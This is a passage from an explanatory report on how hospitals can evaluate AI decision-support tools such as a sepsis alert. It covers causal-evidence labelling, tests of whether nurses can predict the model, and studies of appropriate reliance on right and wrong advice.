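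Experiments on genes provide a stricter test, because biologists can alter a gene and see what happens. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that used PC to look for genes affecting when the plant *Arabidopsis* flowers, with data on 21,326 genes from only 47 samples. Biologists already knew that five of the 25 highest-ranked genes affected flowering. They were able to test nine of the others and confirmed an effect for four, but not for the other five. That is an impressive result for a laboratory shortlist, but it would be a poor record for advice about treatment.

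CausalBench, a larger benchmark, uses more than 200,000 measurements of cells in which researchers had suppressed individual genes. Methods given the results of these interventions generally did no better on the benchmark than methods given only data from undisturbed cells. The extra information had helped in simulations, which is another reason to distrust simulated results.

### Clinical studies and language models

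Medical researchers use causal discovery mostly to generate ideas about disease. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies that used it. Only one was meant to develop a decision-support tool. In 32, the researchers acknowledged that unmeasured common causes might have affected the results. Fifty reported no validation of the causal graph, and only four checked it on an independent dataset.

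One of the better tests of causal discovery algorithms relied on a premise that hardly anyone disputes, that a placebo has no effect on survival. Researchers studying deaths from heart disease compared several algorithms on whether their results matched this premise. The algorithms did significantly better when experts supplied prior knowledge, such as which causal links were impossible.

Language models can supply such knowledge with little effort. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which caused the other. It was right 97% of the time, better than algorithms that analyse the data. But its answers drew on what people had already written about those variables, and the pairs came from a public test that was probably in its training data. Liu and colleagues recommend combining language models with causal discovery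 in medicine. Xingyu Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a language model should only help an algorithm search for the causal graph, and should not be used to determine which arrows belong in it.

A language model's causal graph is best treated as an informed opinion that doesn't account for how a particular hospital works. Newer models have more medical knowledge than GPT-4 did, and their graphs would no doubt show asthma making pneumonia more dangerous. But the medical literature doesn't include the fact that matters most for interpreting this hospital's records, which is that it sends patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Staff can supply such facts and check each proposed arrow against them.

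### Should a model use only causes?

As part of inherently safe design, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend excluding inputs that have no causal link to the outcome, since such inputs can be shortcuts. They accept that this may reduce accuracy on standard tests, but consider the lower uncertainty worth it.

Removing test orders may reduce the sepsis alert's usefulness less than the drop in measured sensitivity suggests. If the alert lost 25 of its 60 correct alerts, as in the audit example, its measured sensitivity would fall from 60% to 35%, but the lost alerts would all be for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

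A more serious objection is that nobody has a complete list of causes. Developers would have to get it from experts, who may be wrong, or from causal discovery, which relies on its own assumptions. *The Causal Plausibility Decision in Healthcare* (Rajput, Kaltoft and Dowie, 2022) endorses a similar complaint, that the computer scientist Judea Pearl never explains where researchers should get the causal diagram he says they must draw before they can interpret data.

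Taken literally, a rule that allows only causes of the outcome as inputs would remove some of the best ones and keep some of the most dangerous. Fever is an effect of sepsis, so the rule would exclude it, but a diagnostic model needs such effects. Asthma does affect the risk of dying from pneumonia, so the rule would have left it in the pneumonia model, where it led the model to underestimate the risk to patients with asthma.

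A narrower rule works better for the sepsis alert. For each input, the developer asks staff why it is related to sepsis and whether the reason involves something staff do. Fever is related to sepsis because of the body's response to infection, which is much the same in every hospital. Test orders are related to sepsis because doctors order tests when they suspect it, and low death rates among patients with asthma result from admission policy. The developer needs to remove inputs that depend on what staff do, or explicitly model the treatment behind them. Staff can answer these questions for 20 inputs in an afternoon, without a complete causal graph.

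### Opaque causal models

Models that estimate the effects of treatments directly can be as hard to interpret as any other model. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) examines the causal forest, which combines thousands of decision trees to estimate how much a treatment would help each kind of person. Nobody can follow how that many trees produce one estimate.

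Estimates of a treatment's effect are harder to check than forecasts. A hospital can compare a forecast of death with what happened, but no patient is both treated and untreated, so the records never contain the true effect for any one patient. A developer has to assume that the model has adjusted for every important difference between treated and untreated people, because the accuracy of its estimates can't be measured directly on cases held back from training.

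Rehill and Biddle tried common ways of making a model understandable on a causal forest that estimated the effect of raising the school leaving age in Australia. They found existing explanation tools poorly suited, and simplifying the forest into a readable model increased its error unacceptably. This was one case in education policy, and a readable model might do well enough in another. In their account, analysts and decision-makers need transparency to understand the effects and spot mistakes in the model, while the people affected need it to hold someone accountable. A hospital that buys such a model should at least give its clinicians a list of the factors the model adjusts for, because they may notice that one is missing.

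### Labelling causal claims by their evidence

A practical rule is to let the evidence determine what the screen may say. The hospital could write this into its contract:

| Claim | Evidence required | What staff may see |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A test on local patients | "33% of patients with this score have sepsis" |
| Possible cause | A graph from an algorithm, a language model or an expert | Nothing on the ward; the claim goes to researchers as a question to test |
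| Effect estimated from records | A target trial, the factors adjusted for, and how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result | "Estimated from past records, not tested in a trial" |
| Effect shown in a trial | A randomised trial in similar patients | The size of the effect, its range and the patients tested |

A target trial is the experiment the analyst would have run if possible. According to *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), its description should cover who is eligible, the treatments being compared, how patients come to receive them, the outcome, when follow-up starts and ends, and how the analyst will compare the groups. Writing this down exposes vague claims such as "early treatment saves lives," which has to become something like "antibiotics within one hour of an alert, compared with within six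 hours, reduce deaths within 30 days."

Claims about the alert's effects also need to be labelled as causal or correlational. Epic's sepsis model, for example, has been associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths, but a supplier could not present such a figure as lives saved unless a trial had compared wards with and without the alert.

Even with the labels, someone must decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Rajput and colleagues discuss an analysis of 3.8 million people in which dog owners were 24% less likely to die during the study period. The analysis didn't adjust for other differences between owners and non-owners, such as their initial health. A tool that gives lifestyle advice must either list getting a dog as an option or leave it out, and either choice could be a mistake. Rajput and colleagues argue that the choice depends on which mistake would be worse, and that researchers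 have no special authority to make that judgment for a patient. Weak evidence may be enough for someone who would enjoy having a dog anyway, but a hospital that wants to keep pneumonia patients out of intensive care because a model rates them as low risk should insist on a trial.

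## Testing whether users can predict the model

A nurse who knows how the sepsis alert behaves can often predict whether it will flag a patient. The hospital's fourth requirement is that, after training, nurses' predictions are right at least 75% of the time on average. Predicting the alert's errors matters most, because a nurse who expects it to miss sepsis in a patient on steroids will examine that patient without waiting for it.

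### Why asking people is not enough

Asking nurses whether they understand the alert would be easier than testing them but less reliable, because people often overestimate their understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion in people without technical training who had studied SHAP explanations, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Participants became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers examined their understanding.

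*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 200 people thought they understood a simulated AI with how well they could predict its answers. The AI sorted line graphs into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured band showed participants where to look. For some participants, the researchers shifted the band so that it only partly covered the right stretch. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. They were right 69% of the time when the whole band was in the right place, 54% when 70% of the band was, and 52.5% when 55% was. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In the last two groups, 40% and 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

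Asking people to describe the model's rule is not a reliable test either. Of the 23 participants who had a fully correct band and predicted at least 80% of the answers, 11 could not name the rule. They may have learned it without being able to put it into words. Bedside nurses need to predict the model's answers more than they need to describe its rule, but nurses who train others need to do both. Weller suggests having people explain the system to a newcomer and then testing the newcomer, which would suit trainers.

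### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Who takes part | With the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task, or part of it | Nurses look after simulated patients with the alert running, and researchers count the missed cases |
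| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Nurses or members of the public predict the alert's output from patient records |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | An engineer counts the model's rules or measures an explanation's faithfulness |

The first level gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the third mainly for kinds of model that people have already been shown to understand. The experiment by Baer and colleagues supports this caution. Users did not do detectably worse with explanations that were 55% correct than with those that were 70% correct, and many who had perfect explanations did little better than guessing. A supplier's faithfulness score therefore can't replace a test with nurses.

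### Running the test

Prediction tests belong to the second level and come in two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and the model's output, and then predict the output after a change to the case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed a procedure for both that separates the effect of the explanations from everything else people learn. A hospital could adapt the forward version as follows:

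1. Nurses study 16 past cases, each with the patient's record and the alert's output but no explanation.
2. They put these away and predict the output for 20 new cases.
3. Half of the nurses, chosen at random, study the first 16 cases again with explanations. The others, the control group, study them again without.
4. All the nurses predict the same 20 cases again, still without having seen the answers.

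Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after they saw explanations. Adding a control group shows how much of any improvement comes from a second look at the examples. Nurses should not see explanations for the 20 test cases, since an explanation that includes a risk of 40% reveals the answer. They must also answer every case, or an explanation that applies to only a few patients will look better than it is.

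In the counterfactual version, a nurse might see the record of a patient whom the alert flagged, along with the explanation, and then the same record with a normal temperature instead of a fever. The nurse then predicts whether the alert would still go off. The output should change in half of these cases, so that nobody can do well by always answering "the same as before".

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, who predicted how models would classify film reviews and people's incomes. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that showed the most similar stored example raised accuracy on altered cases by almost 10 points, from 63%. No other result was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so about one would have looked significant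 by chance. Most estimates had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could have missed useful effects.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They gave some of the highest ratings to a display that combined four methods, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation highly.

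### Predicting an output and recognising a mistake

People can predict what a model will do and still fail to notice that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, four groups used a model based on either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

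Participants who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output best. That formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Participants who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Seeing the simple formula did not lead participants to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by copying it.

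The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. Participants who saw a formula made larger errors on this apartment than those who did not. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they also stayed closer to the model's prediction of about $1.5 million. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave similar results.

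Some participants who saw no formula expected the model to allow for the apartment's odd layout, so they guessed its prediction too low. They were worse at predicting the output but better at judging the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment, and that having just predicted a high output made a high price seem reasonable. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula disappeared. In the fourth, a warning that the layout was unusual removed most of the disadvantage and improved people's estimates.

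The participants were members of the public and the formula was simple, so the effect may be larger or smaller for nurses. But for each test case, the hospital should ask nurses both whether the alert will go off and whether it will be right. A nurse who answers only the first question correctly may know exactly when the alert will stay silent and still be wrongly reassured when it does.

### Choosing the cases

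A badly chosen set of cases lets nurses pass without knowing anything about the alert. Suppose a nurse is perfect at recognising sepsis and assumes that the alert is too. Another nurse always predicts "no alert". Their expected scores depend on how the hospital picks the cases:

| Test cases | Assumes the alert is always right | Always predicts "no alert" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients picked at random | 84% | 82% |
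| Half flagged, half not | 64% | 50% |
| Equal numbers of correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correct silences | 50% | 50% |

With random patients, both nurses would pass. The hospital's original requirement, that half the cases be ones the alert had flagged, stops the second nurse but still gives the first a 14-point advantage. Hase and Bansal used the third method, which gives neither nurse an advantage. For a 20-case test, the hospital would pick five cases of each kind.

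The hospital should also include unusual patients, such as those who have just had surgery, have a very low temperature or have no recent blood count. It should report the results for these patients separately, because there will be too few of them to affect the average much.

### Setting the pass mark and the sample size

The pass mark should follow from the harm the hospital wants to prevent. Its safety target requires staff to find 65% of the septic patients the alert misses. Suppose that staff find 80% of these patients when they expect the alert to miss them, and 20% when they don't. If $q$ is the share of missed cases they expect, they need

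$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) \geq 0.65,$$

which means that $q$ must be at least 75%. This mark has to apply to the missed cases themselves. A nurse who predicts all ten correct outputs and only half of the ten errors would also score 75% overall, but would be no better than a coin toss on the cases that matter most.

The number of nurses determines how precise the average is. When planning their experiment, Baer and colleagues assumed that people's scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 30 nurses, the margin of error is then

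$$1.96 \times \frac{17.3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 6 \text{ points}.$$

If the nurses average 75%, their true average could plausibly be between 69% and 81%. To show that it is at least 75%, they would have to average about 81% in the test. Testing fifty nurses would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point benefit from explanations, the hospital needs about 47 nurses in each of the two groups it compares. With fewer, it can measure how much each nurse improves between the two rounds, which removes some of the variation between nurses.

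The average can also combine two very different groups. In the experiment with graphs, the 69% average under perfect explanations came from some people who scored very well and others who did little better than guessing. The hospital should therefore report how many nurses score at least 15 out of 20, since someone who guesses has only a 2% chance of doing so.

### Explanations from language models

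Explanations written by a language model can make people more confident without making them much better at predicting its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people saw how GPT-4, now an old model, had answered a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a related one. Accuracy was 61.4% without the model's explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also settled the second question. Some persuasive but irrelevant details led people to abandon correct predictions.

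Replacing human test-takers with language models would make such tests much cheaper, but it can give misleading results. On a larger set of questions, Hong and Roth found that explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people had also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

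Other studies, in which language models do the predicting, disagree about whether explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers contained useful information for predicting their behaviour, for every model tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, and found that ordinary explanations did not help. Models trained to explain themselves gave specific but often wrong explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The results may differ because mistakes are harder to predict, and mistakes are what ward staff most need to predict.

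A language model may also pass the test without using the explanations. *ConSim* (2025) introduced an automated test in which a language model learns from examples and explanations, then predicts another model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that, on several datasets, a language model scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Always choosing the true answer would have scored 50%, so the language model must have predicted many of the other model's mistakes without any explanations.

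When Poché and colleagues replaced the names of the answers with codes, the best "explanation" only revealed what each code stood for. They used fairly small language models, and larger ones may behave differently. A supplier could still use an automated test to discard poor explanations early, but the hospital should require results from tests with nurses.

### Supervising under time pressure

Air traffic controllers and operators of unmanned vehicles have to keep track of what a system is doing while the situation changes, so they can't study 16 examples before each decision. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model, called situation awareness-based agent transparency, of what such operators need to know. It builds on Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will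 happen next. The table uses invented messages to show how Chen's model applies to a tool that helps controllers space landing aircraft.

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals, current state and plan | "Planned gap: 4.5 nautical miles" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it works under | "The aircraft ahead is heavy and will slow down early" |
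| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty | "Expected gap at landing: 4.1 to 4.8 miles" |

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles in a simulation, and a software agent recommended two plans for each mission, one as its first choice. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant used three displays: one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three. Performance and trust increased as the displays showed more information, but workload and response times did not. The performance gain matters more, because trust could also have risen if participants had accepted bad plans more readily.

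More information does not always help. In 2016 Julia Wright and colleagues reported an experiment in which participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Participants were less likely to accept the suggestions uncritically when they were shown some of the agent's reasoning, but adding details that were hard to interpret made uncritical acceptance more likely again.

A later review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir covered 17 experiments on automation in safety-critical work. When operators responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency generally improved their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. Operators may lose track of the main display if they have to look at a second screen for the system's reasons.

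These experiments mostly measured decisions, not predictions of what the system would do. Researchers could measure both with a technique Endsley developed, in which they pause a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask participants what is happening. They might ask a controller what gap the tool will recommend for the next pair of aircraft and whether that gap will be large enough. This tests predictions under realistic pressure, because the controller has been managing traffic until the screens go blank.

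### Advice that matches a controller's own strategy

Air traffic controllers can find it easier to accept a system that solves problems as they do. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested this in a 2014 study. Experienced controllers first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft. In a later session, the researchers showed them the same traffic, disguised so that they would not recognise it, along with what looked like automated advice. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster, although they still rejected some.

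The other solutions also came from qualified controllers, so rejecting them did not show better judgment. The controllers may have rejected good advice because it was unfamiliar. A tool that imitates each controller would reduce this problem, and controllers could easily predict it by asking themselves what they would do. But it would tend to repeat their mistakes, so it would be a poor safeguard against them.

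If a tool agrees with a controller in 80% of cases, the controller can score 80% on a prediction test just by assuming the tool will do what they would do. The test should therefore include equal numbers of cases where the tool follows the controller's usual strategy and cases where it departs from it. Controllers who predict the departures badly need to learn why the tool differs, especially if its solutions are safer.

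### What to change after a failed test

A failed test shows that people have not learned to predict the model, but it doesn't show why. The hospital can find out by changing one thing at a time and testing again with new cases.

If even the supplier's engineers can't predict the alert from the model's full documentation, the problem is probably the model. The hospital can ask for one with fewer inputs, or for an additive model whose curves change smoothly. It would then have to check that the gain in predictability justifies any loss of accuracy.

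If nurses predict the model well when they have plenty of time but badly at the pace of the ward, the hospital should change the display. The apartment experiments suggest warning staff about unusual cases and hiding the model's formula until someone asks for it. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) likewise recommends showing simple information first and details later. In its study of a program that judged the mood of people's writing, users expected a version that coloured each word to perform better, but changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the colours distracted them. The paper also suggests that early simplicity can help by hiding possible errors. That may be acceptable in a mood tracker, but a hospital should keep the warning about steroids when it simplifies the explanation.

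If some nurses do well with a display and others using the same display are close to guessing, the problem is more likely to be training. In the experiment with graphs, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured band when asked for the AI's rule, so they may never have learned to look at the line beneath it. Nurses can practise on the alert's past errors, with feedback after each prediction, and they should practise again when an update changes the errors it makes.

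If nurses still can't predict which patients the alert will miss, the hospital can't count on them to catch those cases. It needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on their predictions, such as a routine sepsis check for every patient on steroids, whether or not the alert has gone off.

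## Testing whether users rely on the advice at the right times

Nurses who can predict the sepsis alert's mistakes may still go along with them on a busy night. The hospital's fifth requirement is therefore that staff act on 90% of correct alerts, reject 75% of false ones and find 65% of the cases the alert misses. The hospital tests this by watching staff make decisions about simulated patients with known diagnoses, deliberately including some the alert gets wrong.

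### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Most researchers use a two-step procedure. A participant studies a case and records a decision, then sees the advice and can change it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this procedure. Researchers should then score responses to right and wrong advice separately, as in the hospital's pass marks.

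Suppose staff make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, with advice that is right for 80 of them. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 81 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 17 |

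With the advice alone, staff make 80 correct decisions, as many as the model would make by itself. Adding the explanation raises the total to 81, so a supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement. Staff now reject right advice in 2 cases instead of 8, but they follow wrong advice in 17 cases instead of 12. If following wrong advice does $c$ times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is $8 + 12c$ without the explanation and $2 + 17c$ with it. The explanation therefore increases total harm whenever $c$ is above 1.2.

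The first decisions show how this happens. Suppose staff were initially right about 60 of the 80 patients with right advice and 10 of the 20 with wrong advice, and that nobody abandoned a right answer when the advice agreed with it. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such data in 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how well people accept help, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how well they resist bad advice:

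$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

With the advice alone, RAIR is 12 out of 20 (60%) and RSR is 8 out of 10 (80%). With the explanation, RAIR rises to 90% and RSR falls to 30%. Staff's first decisions, made before they saw the advice, also show how much of the harm the advice caused. Staff were already wrong about ten of the patients for whom the advice was wrong, so the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one twice without the explanation and seven times with it.

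Some common measures don't account for whether the advice was right, so they can't show whether users relied on it at the right times. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the advice switched to it. In the example, the explanation raises the agreement fraction from 84% to 95% and the switch fraction from 47% to 83%.

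### Choosing a measure

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of judging reliance in the experiments they reviewed:

- The traditional view compares the final decision with the advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Ten experiments took this view.
- The appropriateness view uses RAIR and RSR, so it counts only the cases where either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both. Ten experiments took this view.
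- The dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, classifies every combination of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Two experiments took this view.

"Over-reliance" can therefore refer to very different numbers. In the example, staff without the explanation followed 12 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance of 60%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the number of right decisions people abandoned by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with the advice, which gives 2 out of 30, or 7%. A contract that limits over-reliance has to specify which cases the denominator counts.

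The hospital uses the traditional measures to decide whether the sepsis alert passes, since the wrong treatment harms a patient whatever the doctor first thought. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are more useful after a failed test, when the hospital wants to know whether staff abandoned correct judgments or were wrong from the start.

The two-step procedure may itself reduce over-reliance, because asking for a first decision makes people think before they see the advice. On the ward, the alert usually comes first, so the hospital should run the final test with the alert appearing as it normally would, and have a separate group judge the same patients without it. The cases also need to include patients without sepsis for whom the alert correctly does not fire, or staff will learn to treat every absent alert as a missed case. If 30 staff each judge eight false alerts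 and reject 75% of them, the margin of error is at least 5.5 percentage points, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

A questionnaire can't replace the test, though it would be cheaper. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

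A test that includes only good advice can't show whether users would reject bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that all the diagnostic advice in its pilot was correct. In such a test, an explanation that made people accept all advice, good or bad, would look like a complete success.

### Clinicians with bad advice

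In a US experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

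Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better with the biased models than those who didn't, but this could be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even a 7.2-point gain would offset less than two-thirds of the harm the biased models caused.

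The harm from the biased predictions was also far larger than the benefit from the standard ones. A hospital using the model without heat maps would have lost all the benefit of the standard predictions if about one case in five came with a biased one.

The gain from explaining good advice is uncertain too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

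Trials with language models have found clinicians making both kinds of mistake. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual reference sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it gained little from it.

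Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether 44 doctors in Pakistan would follow wrong advice after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's answers. Doctors given ordinary ChatGPT advice on six cases scored 84.9%, while those given advice with planted errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice.

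### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Most experiments on reliance use members of the public, including 20 of the 22 in the 2026 review. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two crowds was larger. When the model was wrong about the crowds, people were right 71% of the time without its answer and 35% of the time with it. Across both tasks, they rejected 28.7% of wrong advice and 9.5% of right advice, so they could tell the two apart somewhat, but not nearly well enough.

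Suresh and colleagues gave participants short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and prediction for the case. Watching was optional for some questions and required for others. They found that this information made people follow the model's advice more often without making them more accurate, even when the video showed that the model had been very unsure.

Earlier studies had seemed more encouraging because people did better with explained advice than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an explained prediction, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

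Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On every task, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence, because the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

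A pilot study suggested that highlighting the words that supported the second most likely answer, as well as those that supported the first, could reduce this effect. Participants were less inclined to accept a wrong answer, but their overall accuracy was no better. A later version that highlighted support for both answers only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve results either.

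In an experiment much like the example with 100 patients, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

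| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Participants with the fuller display made more correct decisions because they agreed with the AI more often, and most of its advice was right. Mishra and colleagues made sure the AI was right equally often whether the two separate verdicts matched or conflicted, but participants still treated a match as proof that the AI was right and ignored a conflict. Every group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting all of the advice.

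*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were better at accepting right advice when the explanation gave examples than when it listed important features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think before they answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people recruited online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI recognised the ingredients and suggested replacements, sometimes wrongly. One group had no AI, and two groups saw its suggestions and explanations at once, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure.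 The other three groups each had to do something first:

- ask for the suggestion by clicking a button;
- make their own choice, then see the suggestion and revise the choice if they wanted to;
- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the picture.

These three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing everything at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a hospital that chose a display based on staff preference could easily choose the wrong one. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others.

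A nurse can't wait 30 seconds for each of many alerts, and an alert for sepsis can't stay hidden until somebody asks for it. A hospital could instead have a doctor who opens the alert record the most likely cause of the patient's symptoms before seeing the model's reasons. Staff would probably dislike this step, so the hospital should check that they don't just type the same word every time.

### When an answer is cheap to check

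People often accept advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it's worth. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. In hard mazes, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, because tracing it was much faster than solving the maze. In easy mazes, it made no difference, because people could easily check the answer without it. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned more money.

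*In Search of Verifiability*, a paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld from the same year, argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. A heat map on a lung X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's answer, but a doctor still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia.

This may explain the contrasting results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 100 people tried to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They were right 25% of the time alone and 54–61% of the time with help from an AI. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing the AI's answer alone and seeing it with an explanation, heat map or probabilities. In another experiment, 80 people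 answered logic questions that the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

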